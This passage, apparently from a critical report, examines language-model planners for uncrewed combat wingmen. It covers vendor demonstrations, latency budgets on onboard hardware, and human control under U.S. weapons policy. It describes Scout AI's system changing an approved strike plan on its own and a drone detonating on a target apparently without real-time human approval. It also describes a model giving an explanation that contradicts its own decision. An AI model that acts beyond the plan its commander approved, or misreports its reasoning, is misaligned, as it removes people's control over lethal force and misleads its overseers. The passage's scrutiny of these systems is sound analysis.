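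Raft also claims that in Las Vegas Starsage identified and responded to hostile formations with a 99 per cent success rate in under two seconds. The sensor data were simulated, and the company does not say how many formations there were or what it counted as a success. Even if the figure is right, language models may have played no part in the result.

### Anduril's four drones and their code words

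On 10 September 2024, Anduril showed reporters in West Texas how one engineer could command four small jet drones by voice and keyboard. The drones took off, patrolled, and sent one of the four to intercept a simulated enemy aircraft. Anduril paid for the reporters' travel.

According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Sneak Peek*, the engineer needed only three words, "Mustang, fence in," to set the whole formation in motion. The software prompted the engineer for permission to intercept the approaching aircraft, and the engineer gave it. When the aircraft entered a forbidden zone, the software prompted the engineer for permission to engage, and the engineer ordered one particular drone to do so.

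A few words were enough because people had done most of the work before take-off. Mission planners could choose from ready-made behaviours and formations, draw the area the drones should patrol, and require the drones to request permission before engaging. Planners could presumably also leave that requirement off, so the settings need as much scrutiny as the software.

Neither the magazine's report nor Axios' *In remote Texas, Anduril probes future of drone warfare* (2024) mentions a language model. The software converted speech to text and back, and worked with brevity codes, the standard code words of American and NATO pilots. A simple table could link each code word to a behaviour. If there was a language model between the microphone and the drones, it was a Level 1 parser with very little to interpret.

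Nobody jammed the radio links during the demonstration, and it produced no measurements. Anduril told the reporters that its test campaign included more than 200 live flights and 40,000 simulations, but neither report gives a success rate for them. Axios reports that the drones' routes were not planned in advance, while Air & Space Forces Magazine points out that an observer could not know how much of the event Anduril had programmed beforehand.

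### RTDynamics: one model for each simulated fighter

RTDynamics makes add-ons for VR-Forces, a simulation program that armed forces use for training and analysis. The company gives each simulated fighter its own connection to a language model and its own record of past exchanges. Halldale's *AI Agents Now Manage Fighter Formations in Simulation* (2025) describes a demonstration in which an operator gave orders to a whole formation in ordinary language. The models interpreted the orders and coordinated the fighters' manoeuvres, while the company's conventional software simulated the flying.

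The new feature was that the fighters acted as a group and shared information, including earlier orders. The operator ordered a patrol with a particular waypoint, direction and altitude, then diverted the formation to deal with enemy aircraft. Afterwards he could say "resume CAP", short for combat air patrol, and the fighters returned to the original settings.

Reusing the details of the last patrol order is convenient, and a second in command would do the same. But a pilot who doesn't repeat the details misses the chance to check them. If a storm had moved over the waypoint during the fight, "resume CAP" would have sent the formation into it unless something else intervened. A wingman could reduce the risk by reading the settings back before it acts. Ordinary software could also store and recall the last patrol order, so the example does not show that the task needs a language model.

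Halldale's article describes no authorisation step and no measurements, and it reads like the developer's own account. *Towards Human Engagement with Realistic AI Combat Pilots* (Selmonaj, Del Rio and colleagues, 2025) describes learned combat agents in the same simulator, so a proper comparison should be possible.

### A German study in which the model assigns the targets

In the Beihang design, only the pilot allocates targets. Autenrieb and Ostermann (2025), of the German Aerospace Center, gave that decision to a language model in *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making*. They simulated ten interceptor missiles defending three sites against ten incoming targets. A model planning for several wingmen would have to make the same kind of decision, though for aircraft rather than missiles.

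The software periodically sent GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, the distances and closing speeds, the time until each target would reach its site, and the importance of each threat and site. The model returned a list assigning one target to each interceptor, usually within one or two seconds. Conventional software checked the list and guided the interceptors. If the list was malformed, it asked the model again, and if the model kept failing, it used a conventional assignment program. These checks can catch an impossible list, but not a poor one that is valid. Autenrieb and Ostermann do not describe any step where a person approves an assignment.

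The interceptors stopped all ten targets, which did not manoeuvre to escape. But the conventional programs did about as well in this scenario, the only one the researchers reported.

How much the model contributed even to this result is unclear. In the published procedure, a conventional program or a random draw makes the first assignment. The model takes over at the next decision, when it receives the previous list with an instruction to keep it unless a change is clearly better. If the conventional program had made a good list, a model that only copied it would have done well. Autenrieb and Ostermann praise the steadiness of the assignments and the quality of the first one, but copying would also produce steady assignments, and the model did not make the first one.

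They also count it as an advantage that engineers no longer have to choose numerical weights for factors such as distance and urgency. But people still supply the scores for threats and sites, and still instruct the model to prefer short distances and protect important sites. The only change is that a neural network now makes the trade-off between these aims, instead of a formula that anyone can inspect.

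### Scout AI: approval for the plan, then a strike

Scout AI, a Californian company founded in 2024, has delegated the most to a language model in a test with real vehicles. Its system, Fury Orchestrator, commanded a ground vehicle and several drones in central California. According to the company's announcement (Scout AI, 2026), a commander states an objective in ordinary language and Fury writes a plan. Once the commander approves it, Fury gives each vehicle its tasks and follows their progress. The vehicles' existing flight and driving software remains unchanged.

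In *AI agents push battlefield autonomy closer to reality in military tests*, Jacobs gives more details of what is evidently the same test. A model with more than 100 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, planned the mission. It delegated the work to models with about 10 billion parameters on the ground vehicle and the drones, which sent commands to the driving and flight software. The ground vehicle drove to a waypoint and released the drones. One drone found the target, an unarmed truck, and detonated an explosive charge on impact.

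Jacobs writes that this happened "without real-time human intervention", while Scout AI states that the system keeps a human operator "in the loop for supervision". The two accounts are compatible if the commander approved the plan at the start and then watched, but a person who watches is usually described as "on the loop" rather than "in the loop". Jacobs also writes that the drone received "computational clearance" to detonate, which suggests that software gave the final permission.

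The commander's approval of the plan also gives him less control than it seems to, because Fury changes the plan as the situation develops. According to Scout AI, when one drone found the truck, Fury redirected the other vehicles and arranged the next actions by itself. The company does not explain which changes would need the commander's approval again. Without such a rule, Fury could carry out a plan that he had not approved.

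Neither account includes measurements such as the number of attempts, the rate of wrong identifications or the response times. The announcement comes from the company itself, and Jacobs relies partly on what its chief executive, Colby Adcock, told Wired. New Atlas' *Fury platform brings agentic AI to battlefield drones* also uses the company's video to present the strike. A video of one success shows that the parts can work together, but not how often they do. Jacobs reports that Scout AI expects to need at least another year of development before the system is ready for use. He also cites Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who favours military AI but warns that it is difficult to verify that such models behave reliably.

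### The case for using a language model

Kevin Chlan, a former fighter pilot who works for Anduril, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that no pilot wants to fly a fighter while telling each robot individually what to do, and that the pilot should be able to give a team his intent. This is a good argument for capable wingmen, but it does not show that they need a language model. Defense Advancement's *Airborne Battle Management Demonstrated with AI-Controlled Aircraft* describes a Lockheed Martin test in which a person aboard one jet assigned targets by touchscreen to two AI-controlled jets, which then worked together to defeat two mock enemies. The touchscreen menu was enough for the person to command the jets without directing every move.

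A language model's clearest advantage over a menu is that it can accept free wording. In Yuan and colleagues' example, the pilot corrected the number of drones with one more sentence instead of finding the right field in a form. Anduril's engineers similarly argue that pilots would find it easiest to talk to uncrewed aircraft exactly as they do to crewed ones. But in the air, pilots talk to one another largely in brevity codes, which are designed to be short and unambiguous. In the most urgent moments, then, a pilot's spoken orders to an uncrewed wingman would be close to choices from a fixed list. Free wording probably matters more for unusual requests, when there is time to check that the aircraft has understood.

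Pilots' jargon is another difficulty. A team at MIT Lincoln Laboratory is adapting a system called ARCADE to help Air Force pilots review their missions. Heier, one of its developers, warns that commercial language models don't handle this jargon, and that pilots will adopt the system only if they trust it.

Another argument is that a language model can explain its decisions, whereas a learned combat agent outputs only numbers. Autenrieb and Ostermann call their model's assignments interpretable, but the sample answer in their paper undermines this claim. It includes the explanation that interceptors 4 and 8 have new targets, although the list of targets is identical to the previous one. They present the answer as a potential response, so it may only be a careless illustration. It still illustrates the danger that a language model can produce a fluent reason that does not match its decision.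 A few lines of ordinary code could compare the two lists and report the changes correctly.

The most ambitious argument is that general knowledge might help a language model cope with situations that neither a menu's designers nor a learned combat agent's training had covered. Yuan and colleagues give the example of airports hit by snowstorms, which a planner with common sense would avoid but their own Level 1 parser cannot. Scout AI claims that Fury has a practical version of this advantage, because it reads an unfamiliar vehicle's documentation and then writes commands in the format the vehicle accepts.

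There is little evidence for this. The snow example describes a hope for future systems, and Scout AI has published no tests of Fury on vehicles that were new to it. In the German study, the model performed no better with its general knowledge than conventional programs did. Dantas even told his models to answer only from the manual, which makes sense if a plausible answer from another source could mislead a pilot.

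A model with general knowledge may also be less consistent. In *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, Johansson and Riihonen (2025) asked Microsoft's Copilot about its possible military uses, repeated the conversation on another day and received different suggestions for no apparent reason. They consider this unpredictability a serious obstacle and think the best uses are summarising and writing text. Their evidence is a series of chats with a product based on GPT-4 Turbo, now several generations old, and a designer can make a model's answers much more repeatable, as the Beihang group did. But the same sentence producing the same answer is not enough, because the pilot may word an order differently the next day and still need "keep an eye on the north" and "watch the northern side" to produce the same patrol.

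## Whether the model can answer in time

A planner that understands an order however it is worded could still answer too late. The Beihang simulation paused while its language model ran, but in real flight the opponent keeps moving. A single speed requirement for the model would make little sense, because some orders can wait half a minute while some dangers leave less than two seconds to respond.

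### Adding up the delay

The latency T, from an event or order to the wingman's response, is a sum of seven parts:

T = t(sensing) + t(link) + t(reading) + N/r + t(checking) + t(permission) + t(aircraft)

The sensors register what has happened, and the data link carries the report or the order. The model processes its prompt, then generates an answer of N tokens at r tokens per second. Ordinary code checks the answer, and the pilot must reply if the task requires authorisation. The aircraft then needs time to roll, turn or accelerate.

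These times can be added together only if each step has to wait for the one before. A designer could overlap some of the steps, for instance by having the wingman send its request for permission while it is still turning. The sum also leaves out the time the pilot needs to give the order. The Beihang order to take over guiding a missile is 13 words long and would take about five seconds to say at an ordinary speaking rate.

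### What a second costs in the Beihang engagement

At an altitude of 8 km, the speed of sound (Mach 1) is about 308 metres a second. In the Beihang scenario, the wingmen fly at up to Mach 0.85 and their opponents at Mach 1.2. If they fly straight at each other at these speeds, the distance between them shrinks by (0.85 + 1.2) × 308, or about 630 metres, every second. If the model takes five seconds to answer, the aircraft get about 3 km closer in that time.

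The pilot's busiest period begins when he fires his first missile, about 85 km from the opponents, and ends when he turns away at about 60 km. At a closing speed of 630 metres a second, covering those 25 km takes 40 seconds. The opponents slow to Mach 0.85 while guiding their own missiles, which could stretch the period to almost 50 seconds. Both figures assume that the aircraft approach head-on and that the crewed fighter also flies at Mach 0.85. Shi and colleagues do not give its speed, but it can fly faster than the wingmen, which would leave the pilot less time.

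In this period he fires two missiles, starts a descent, approves one launch by each wingman, turns away, and orders each wingman to take over guiding the missile he fired at its target. That makes eight actions, or one every five or six seconds. Saying the last two orders aloud would take a fifth to a quarter of the period before either wingman's model began to read them.

### Language models on hardware that an aircraft could carry

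The most useful measurements come from small computers made for robots, since a wingman could easily carry one. In *EdgeReasoning*, Kubwimana and Huang (2025) timed language models on the Jetson AGX Orin, a board that draws 15 to 60 watts. Both work for NVIDIA, which makes the board. A model with 1.5 billion parameters took about 0.024 seconds to generate each token, one with 8 billion 0.10 seconds, and one with 14 billion 0.19 seconds.

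This is mostly due to memory. For every token the model writes, the processor must fetch nearly all of the model's parameters from memory. At two bytes each, 8 billion parameters fill 16 gigabytes, and the Orin's memory delivers 204.8 gigabytes a second, so writing a token takes at least 0.078 seconds. Reading the prompt is faster per token because the processor can handle many tokens together. For the 8-billion model, Kubwimana and Huang fitted a reading time of 0.104 + 0.00029 I + 0.000000665 I² seconds, where I is the prompt's length in tokens, rounded up to a multiple of 128. A prompt of 256 tokens takes 0.22 seconds.

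The table applies these figures to two kinds of planner. One follows the Beihang procedure and answers two short questions with a single token each. The other writes a plan of 100 tokens (roughly 75 words). The entries marked as assumptions are illustrative, because Shi and colleagues give no times for them.

| Part of the delay | Two one-token answers | 100-token plan | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
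| Sensing | 0.5 s | 0.5 s | Assumption |
| Data link | 0.2 s | 0.2 s | Assumption |
| Reading the prompt | 0.4 s | 0.2 s | Kubwimana and Huang |
| Generating the answer | 0.2 s | 10.0 s | Kubwimana and Huang |
| Checking the answer | 0.1 s | 0.1 s | Assumption |
| Aircraft's response | 1.0 s | 1.0 s | Assumption |
| **Total without permission** | **2.4 s (1.5 km)** | **12.0 s (7.6 km)** | |
| Pilot's permission | 5.0 s | 5.0 s | Assumption |
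| **Total with permission** | **7.4 s (4.7 km)** | **17.0 s (10.7 km)** | |

The Beihang rule that the model may return only numbers therefore makes the wingman safer and much quicker to respond. A real launch would take somewhat longer than the times in the first column, because the model also has to confirm that each subtask has ended before the next can start.

More accurate answers can take far longer. On 150 multiple-choice questions in Kubwimana and Huang's comparison, an ordinary 7-billion-parameter model was right 60.8 per cent of the time and took 0.6 seconds on average. A 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, which writes out its thoughts before answering, was right 80.6 per cent of the time but took 207 seconds. At the Beihang closing speed, the initial gap of about 150 km between the aircraft would shrink by 130 km in that time. The 0.6-second result shows that a larger model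 can answer within a second on such hardware if its answer is only a few tokens long, which qualifies the paper's conclusion that only 1.5-billion-parameter models can.

Khatib, Symeonides and colleagues (2026) tested short answers of this kind in *A Measurement Study of LLM Inference Trade-offs Across Edge Continuum Hardware*. They asked models with 1 to 7 billion parameters to answer 1,531 questions by choosing a single option for each. On the same Jetson board, reading took about a millisecond per token or less. None of the small models was as accurate as GPT-4o, a much larger OpenAI model run in the cloud, which got about 80 per cent right. Both sets of questions cover academic subjects, so they do not show how often a small model would mistake a pilot's order. Matching an order to eight tasks is probably easier, and newer models of the same size may well do better at about the same speed.

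Compressing a model can make it faster. When Kubwimana and Huang stored each parameter in 4 bits instead of 16, the three models answered two to five times as fast. Accuracy fell by about 6 per cent relative to the uncompressed version for the 8-billion-parameter model, and by about 1 per cent or less for the other two.

It is harder to guarantee that an answer will arrive by a deadline. Asking a model to be brief is not enough. The 14-billion-parameter reasoning model wrote four times as many tokens when only asked for a short answer as it did under an enforced limit of 128. But enforcing that limit on the 8-billion-parameter reasoning model left it 34 per cent less accurate than an ordinary model of the same size. Khatib and colleagues report average times and leave the slowest answers, which a wingman's designer would most need to know about, to future work. Several questions arriving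 together would add to the delay, since *Understanding the Performance and Power of LLM Inferencing on Edge Accelerators* (2025) found that processing more prompts at once increased the latency of each.

Heat can also slow a computer during a flight. In *Seeing at the Edge* (2026), the token rate of a Raspberry Pi, a cheap hobby computer, fell by about 24 per cent when its main processor overheated after about 15 minutes. A Jetson in the same study stayed below about 65 °C at around 14 watts. These were bench tests, and an equipment bay in a combat jet could be much hotter.

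The newer Jetson Thor board helps less than its computing power suggests, because its memory is only a third faster than the Orin's. It has 128 gigabytes of memory, according to *Characterizing Vision-Language-Action Models across XPUs* (2026), and can read 273 gigabytes a second. A model with 100 billion parameters, about the minimum size of the planner in Scout AI's strike test, would fit in that memory at 4 bits per parameter. It would need at least 0.18 seconds per token, or 18 seconds for a 100-token plan, unless it used only some of its parameters for each token, as many large models now do.

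A jet could probably power a larger processor than the Thor. *End-to-End Vision-Language-Action Policies for Autonomous Lunar Rover Docking* (2026) compares the Thor with a desktop graphics card that draws up to 575 watts and has a memory bandwidth of 1,792 gigabytes a second. For one robot-control model, it calculates a minimum latency of 340 milliseconds on the Thor and 108 on the card. The measured time on the card was 225 milliseconds, so the Thor would probably also be slower than its theoretical minimum. Memory as fast as the card's would reduce the minimum time for the 8-billion-parameter model to generate a 100-token plan to about 0.9 seconds. Better hardware can reduce generation time more than any other part of the total response time, although such a card would be difficult to cool and protect from vibration.

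### How much delay a pilot can fly with

Thirtyacre (2022), in *Remotely Piloted Aircraft C2 Latency during Air-to-Air Combat*, measured how delay affects pilots flying aircraft by remote control. Twenty-nine fighter pilots with recent flying experience used a virtual-reality simulator that delayed their control inputs by 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 or 1.25 seconds. Each pilot flew against one computer-controlled opponent twice at each delay, once from a fast head-on start and once from a slow side-by-side start, for 348 engagements in total. A score from −1 to 1 rated the pilot's position near the end of each engagement, with 1 meaning directly behind the opponent and pointing at it.

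A delay of 0.25 seconds made no significant difference, and the pilots often did not notice it. At 1.25 seconds, the average score was lower by 0.406 after a fast start and by 0.470 after a slow one. Pilots rolled past the angle they wanted, and at delays of 0.75 seconds or more they also had trouble controlling their speed. In preliminary trials, delays of 1.5 seconds or more caused such severe control problems that the aircraft often hit the ground.

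The pilots usually kept some advantage even at the longest delay, but their aircraft was better than their opponent's. Thirtyacre argues that between equal aircraft, the same loss of position would probably mean defeat.

By this standard, a language model is too slow to steer. Even a pair of one-token answers takes 2.4 seconds in the table, and the model's own share of 0.6 seconds is more than twice the delay that did no harm. However, the study does not show how quickly a wingman needs its orders. The study's pilots had to correct every turn with the delay, whereas a wingman's executor makes those corrections on board. One result suggests that orders could tolerate a longer delay. After a fast start, the score hardly changed between delays of 0.5 and 1 second, possibly because pilots could hold a steady turn with fewer corrections.

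### A language model as the pilot of a simulated drone

Lovaco and colleagues, at Linköping University and the aircraft maker Saab, had a language model decide whether a drone should return and land, a slower task than steering. In their simulation, a battery-powered drone monitored a wildfire. A small version of Google's Gemma 3 replaced the drone's navigation software, while conventional software still flew the aircraft. The prompt gave the model the next waypoint, the battery charge, the remaining range and the distance to the runway. The model answered 1 to return and land or 0 to continue.

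The simulation advanced in steps of 0.005 seconds but called the model only once every ten simulated seconds. Even so, a flight of 5,000 simulated seconds took 1,175 seconds to run on a desktop computer, compared with 12 seconds without the model. Each call therefore took about 2.3 seconds if the software called the model throughout the flight, or longer if it made fewer calls. At 2.3 seconds a call, calling the model at every step would have taken almost four weeks.

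An answer every ten seconds was fast enough for this mission, but the answers were poor. Halfway through the flight, the prompt included a distress call from firefighters. The model sent the drone to circle above them and kept it there until its battery was nearly empty and it was losing height. The model had repeatedly received the battery charge and the distance to the runway, but the prompt did not specify at what charge to turn back.

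Lovaco and colleagues call the outcome promising because the model kept supporting people in danger. They also recognise that the drone could hurt those people if it came down among them, and suggest an energy monitor that would override the model and send the drone home.

### A slow planner above fast executors

The usual way to handle delay is to let the language model plan slowly and leave urgent work to faster software. Robot designers face the same problem with vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and instructions into movements. *SOLAR* (2026) calculates that seven configurations of such models would need, at best, between 3 and 52 milliseconds per run on a Jetson Thor board. None would reach the target of 500 runs a second for controlling motors. *Characterizing Vision-Language-Action Models across XPUs* measured about five runs a second on the same board.

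Air-combat researchers also separate tactics from flying, even when they use no language model. In *BVR Sim* (Sun and Tan, 2026), a simulator for combat beyond visual range, a learned agent chooses a heading, height and speed every 0.4 seconds, while the flight simulation advances in steps of 0.02 seconds or less. Sun and Tan argue that tactical decisions at such distances can be less frequent than movements of the control surfaces. In *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Selmonaj, Del Rio and colleagues (2025) trained a "commander" for close combat that chooses whether each aircraft should attack, engage or defend. It makes a new choice at least once every 15 steps of the agent below it, which is 0.15 seconds if each of those steps is one step of the physics simulation.

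A language model that writes 100-token plans would be about 30 times slower than the tactical layer in *BVR Sim*. This does not rule the model out, because *BVR Sim* chose its decision intervals for training and did not test how slow the upper layer could be. A better test is whether the model can answer in the time each decision can wait.

A twelve-second delay in giving a search order at the start of the Beihang engagement would do little harm, because the engagement begins at about 150 km and, at the usual closing speed, more than a minute and a half passes before the first launch. The same delay would be too long for avoiding a collision, since two wingmen flying head-on at Mach 0.85 would meet about two seconds after coming within 1,000 metres of each other, the distance that triggers the Beihang reflex.

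Orders that are both urgent and verbal are hard to handle in time. If the pilot wants to turn away only after the wingmen have taken over his missiles, he gets closer to the enemy every second they delay. An order to break off an attack is even more urgent. The Beihang library has no such order, and the nearest task, flying away from a target, would have to go through the same two questions as a routine search. A cancel button that bypassed the language model and the queue would be safer, and its message would need no interpretation.

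The arrangement also depends on designers being able to tell in advance which decisions are urgent. For example, a change of patrol area is routine, but it becomes urgent if another aircraft enters the area. If the fast layer has no response to that event, the wingman has to wait for the slow layer.

### Plans that go stale

The situation changes while the model writes a plan for it. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested this effect in three simple computer games that kept running while the model thought. In one of them, the player steers a growing snake around obstacles. When the researchers cut the time per move from 32,000 tokens of thinking to 4,000, the average score of a model that planned at length fell from 0.92 to 0.05, where 1 is the best score. In one round, the snake hit a wall because the model had planned for a position the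 snake had already left.

A second model that gave quick answers handled the time pressure, but its score fell from 0.89 to 0.15 as the games became harder. The best arrangement ran a planner and a quick model side by side and gave the quick model the planner's unfinished reasoning. Time pressure lowered this combination's score from 0.90 to 0.58, which was still much better than the planner alone. On a Jetson Orin, an 8-billion-parameter model would need almost seven minutes to generate even the 4,000 tokens allowed at the fastest setting, so long reasoning of this kind would be useless on board during a fight.

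*Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (Schneider, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) attributes the failures partly to training. Developers normally train models on tasks that pause until the model answers. In two games, a small model trained this way lost at least 97 per cent of its score when the time per move fell from 400 tokens to 50. A model that trained under gradually increasing time pressure, and received new observations while still reasoning, lost 18 per cent on familiar tasks and 31 per cent on an unfamiliar one.

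The side-by-side arrangement did much worse here than in Wen and colleagues' experiments, averaging 18 per cent of the possible score on the unfamiliar tasks, but it also used a smaller model and had far less time. Putting a quick layer beside a slow one therefore does not guarantee good decisions. Fresh information is not enough either if the model has little time to use it. In the snake game, adding observations during the reasoning raised the score on familiar tasks from 0.56 to 0.94 with 200 tokens per move, but only from 0.55 to 0.60 with 50.

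For a wingman, a designer could start from the error that a plan can tolerate and work out how long the model has to answer. Suppose a plan becomes useless once the distance to the opponent has changed by 5 km. At 630 metres a second, that takes 7.9 seconds. The other delays in the table, excluding the pilot's permission, total 2 seconds, leaving 5.9 seconds to generate the answer, or 59 tokens at ten tokens a second.

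The wording of a plan also affects how long it stays valid. "Follow target 1" stays valid longer than "fly to these coordinates and turn left", because the executor can keep updating the target's position after the model has finished. But following target 1 is still wrong if it has landed or turned out to be friendly. Each plan could include the time of the observations it was based on and a list of conditions that must still hold. Ordinary code could then reject the plan if it was too old or a condition had failed. After a rejection, the wingman would need a safe fallback behaviour while it waited for another plan.

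### When a reflex interrupts an order

Fast reflexes can also make an order out of date. If a Beihang wingman leaves its task for 30 seconds to respond to a missile warning, it flies almost 8 km at Mach 0.85 before it resumes. It may then be facing the wrong way, with another friendly aircraft between it and its target.

Shi and colleagues do not specify where in an interrupted task the wingman resumes. Suppose the warning came after the pilot had approved a launch but before the missile had left. If the wingman restarted the launch task, it would turn back towards the target, track it and ask for permission again. This would take longer, but the pilot could judge the new situation. If the wingman continued from the subtask where it had stopped, it could launch using the permission the pilot gave before the interruption.

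Restarting is clearly the safer rule for any task that needs permission, though a search could usually just continue. The software could store whether to restart or continue with each task in the behaviour library, cancel any unused permission when a reflex takes over, and notify the pilot of the cancellation. None of these steps requires a language model, so they would add almost no delay.

### Out of the steering or out of the decision

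Some people argue that air combat is too fast for a person to remain part of it. The table gives this argument some support, because the pilot's permission takes longer than all the other parts of a numbers-only response combined, and an opponent whose aircraft need no permission could fire five seconds earlier. Thirtyacre expects artificial intelligence to fly future combat within visual range. He relates his results to the theory of John Boyd, an American fighter pilot, that the side which observes, decides and acts faster wins. He concludes that a technical delay has an effect similar to that of slow human decisions, and that the two effects add up.

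But his experiment delayed the controls, not the decision to fire. He recommends only automating the control of speed and giving the pilot a display that predicts how the aircraft will respond. This takes over part of the steering but leaves the decision to fire with the person. The Beihang design goes further and gives all of the wingman's steering to software, while the pilot still confirms each attack.

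The effect of a five-second wait for permission depends largely on distance. At 85 km, the gap shrinks by about 3 km during the wait, or less than 4 per cent. In Thirtyacre's fast start, the aircraft were 6.5 km apart and approached at 450 knots each, so they would pass each other after about 14 seconds. A five-second wait would use more than a third of that time. The need for speed is thus a much better reason to remove the person from a close fight than from a long-range one, and most of the Beihang engagement takes place at long range.

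The software's structure can also exclude the pilot from the decision to fire, at any distance. In *BVR Sim*, the agent decides whether to fire in the same 0.4-second cycle in which it chooses a heading and speed. No pilot could approve decisions at that rate. Sun and Tan built the simulator for research and do not propose it as a model for real weapons, but a wingman with the same structure would leave the pilot no time to authorise a launch. Separating the two decisions would let the software keep steering every 0.4 seconds while the pilot decided whether to fire.

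A language-model planner weakens the speed argument for removing the pilot from attack decisions. If the model takes ten seconds to write a 100-token plan and the pilot takes five to approve an attack, the model causes more of the delay. Cutting the plan to 50 tokens would save as much time as removing the approval step.

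## Who decides to fire

A pilot who spends five seconds approving an attack may have chosen the target himself, or he may only be confirming a choice that software made after interpreting a loosely worded order. The request for permission can look the same in both cases.

### "Meaningful control" and "appropriate judgment"

Article 36, a British campaign group, brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate on autonomous weapons in 2013. It argued that a person who presses a fire button whenever a computer prompts him, without understanding what he is attacking, has no real control. In later papers the group asked for predictable technology, accurate information about the target and its surroundings, enough time to judge and step in, and a person who is accountable for the result.

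In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two more general conditions. Under the first, tracking, the system's behaviour must respond to the reasons that matter to the people who design and use it. If a pilot would hold fire because an aircraft is civilian, the wingman must hold fire too. Under the second, tracing, at least one person in the chain of design and use must understand what the system can do and recognise his own moral responsibility for its effects. Neither condition requires a person to approve every shot. A pilot who approves every request without reading it is in the loop, but his reasons don't influence what the wingman attacks.

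The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, requires weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. American diplomats have argued that the appropriate level varies with the weapon and the situation, and that a person can exercise judgment without controlling the weapon directly. A commander who sends a wingman to a carefully chosen area might therefore satisfy the directive even if nobody approves the individual shots. The word "allow" is also weak, because a design can allow the pilot to exercise judgment without leaving enough time to do so.

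The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, compares this wording with that of American allies. Britain requires "appropriate human oversight" and NATO "appropriate levels of judgment and care", though British doctrine also refers to meaningful human control. Whoever applies the rule decides how much oversight is "appropriate". Human Rights Watch (2023) called the American directive an inadequate response to the ethical and legal risks, but accepted that the department was serious about having a process.

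The directive distinguishes semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected, from autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action once activated. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use, but semi-autonomous weapons are exempt. The same wingman with the same missiles could therefore move into the stricter category if a language model replaces a menu and selects the targets.

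### A directive under revision

In March 2026, the Congressional Research Service (2026) still listed the January 2023 version of the directive as the latest. On 5 June, a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered the secretary of defense to update it within 90 days and then review it every year, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline was 3 September, but no new version appears to have come out by early December, so the 2023 text is probably still in force.

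The lack of an announcement is not conclusive, because the Pentagon has changed related rules quietly before. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, says that the Pentagon approved a targeting doctrine in April without telling the public. The doctrine's new chapter on the future describes "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". At present, a human initiates them. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Both statements can be true for now, because the official described current practice.

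Two changes under discussion would directly affect language-model planners. The House Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill would extend the directive to mission planning. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute calls this a "big change". Without this extension, a supplier could argue that its planner is ordinary office software because it never releases a weapon itself. CSIS would go further and treat the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right.

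Just Security favors tightening the directive's definitions over overhauling it, and says people routinely confuse semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and fully autonomous weapons. For wingmen, a clearer definition of target selection would help a lot. If a pilot names "the northern group" and a model decides which aircraft belong to it, the directive should specify whether the pilot has selected those aircraft.

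The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Senate committee's draft would require designs that let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". Responsibility is useful after an accident, but it is not the same as control, because a court or a superior can hold a person responsible for a choice he never made.

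In a letter about the update, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how the department was balancing rapid adoption against the risk of manipulation by adversaries who want to cause friendly fire or civilian deaths. He also asked what safeguards protect civilians in countries that host American forces.

### Permission for a shot, an area or a purpose

The pilot can approve each shot, give permission in advance, or give a general order and leave the rest to the model. The table gives advance permission two rows because permission to attack one aircraft is very different from permission to attack whatever enters an area.

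| Arrangement | Who chooses the target | When a person last decides | Probable category in the 2023 directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission for each shot | The pilot, or software with his agreement | Seconds before launch | Semi-autonomous |
| Advance permission for one target | The pilot | Perhaps minutes before launch | Semi-autonomous |
| Advance permission for an area | Software, using sensor data and a description of permitted targets | When he sets the limits | Autonomous |
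| General order with no later approval | The language model | When he gives the order | Autonomous |

Requiring the pilot to approve each shot best satisfies both of the philosophers' conditions, because the pilot can refuse for a reason that no engineer foresaw, and investigators know whose decision it was. This assumes that a busy pilot can judge the request and that approving it is a real choice. The directive lets software in a semi-autonomous weapon suggest targets as long as the operator selects them, but a pilot who agrees to the only target suggested is barely selecting.

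Giving permission in advance to attack one specific aircraft resembles firing a long-range missile, because in both cases the attack continues after the pilot has decided. The main technical danger is that the software loses track of that aircraft and attacks another one.

A pilot who permits attacks within an area may not know which aircraft the wingman will attack, or when. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) identifies this uncertainty as a central feature of autonomous weapons. An airliner flying at Mach 0.85 covers about 157 km in ten minutes. If the permission lasts that long, an airliner that was far away when the pilot gave it could be in the middle of the area before it expires. Tracking then depends entirely on whether the software recognises airliners.

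There is still a case for letting the pilot give the aircraft permission in advance to fire without approval of each shot. Warships have long had defensive guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles, because a crew may have no time to approve each shot, and a pilot in a close fight may not have time either. The case is stronger over a stretch of sea without civilian traffic than near an air route, and when the permission lasts two minutes rather than twenty. The permission should also expire automatically, since a pilot who has lost the data link cannot withdraw it.

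A language model given a general order, such as "keep the tanker safe", could in one respect track the pilot's reasons better than a fixed rule does. A rule that permits attacks on "fast aircraft within 50 km" has no exception for an airliner unless someone writes one. A language model might understand that a pilot who wants to protect a tanker does not want to shoot down an airliner in the process. But the pilot cannot inspect the model's understanding beforehand. He would have trouble satisfying the tracing condition, because he could not claim to know what the wingman would do with his order.

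### One order, three contacts

Suppose the pilot's display shows two enemy fighters to the north and a slower, unidentified aircraft near them. He tells the second wingman, "Two, take care of the northern group." He means that it should stay between him and the two fighters and report what they do.

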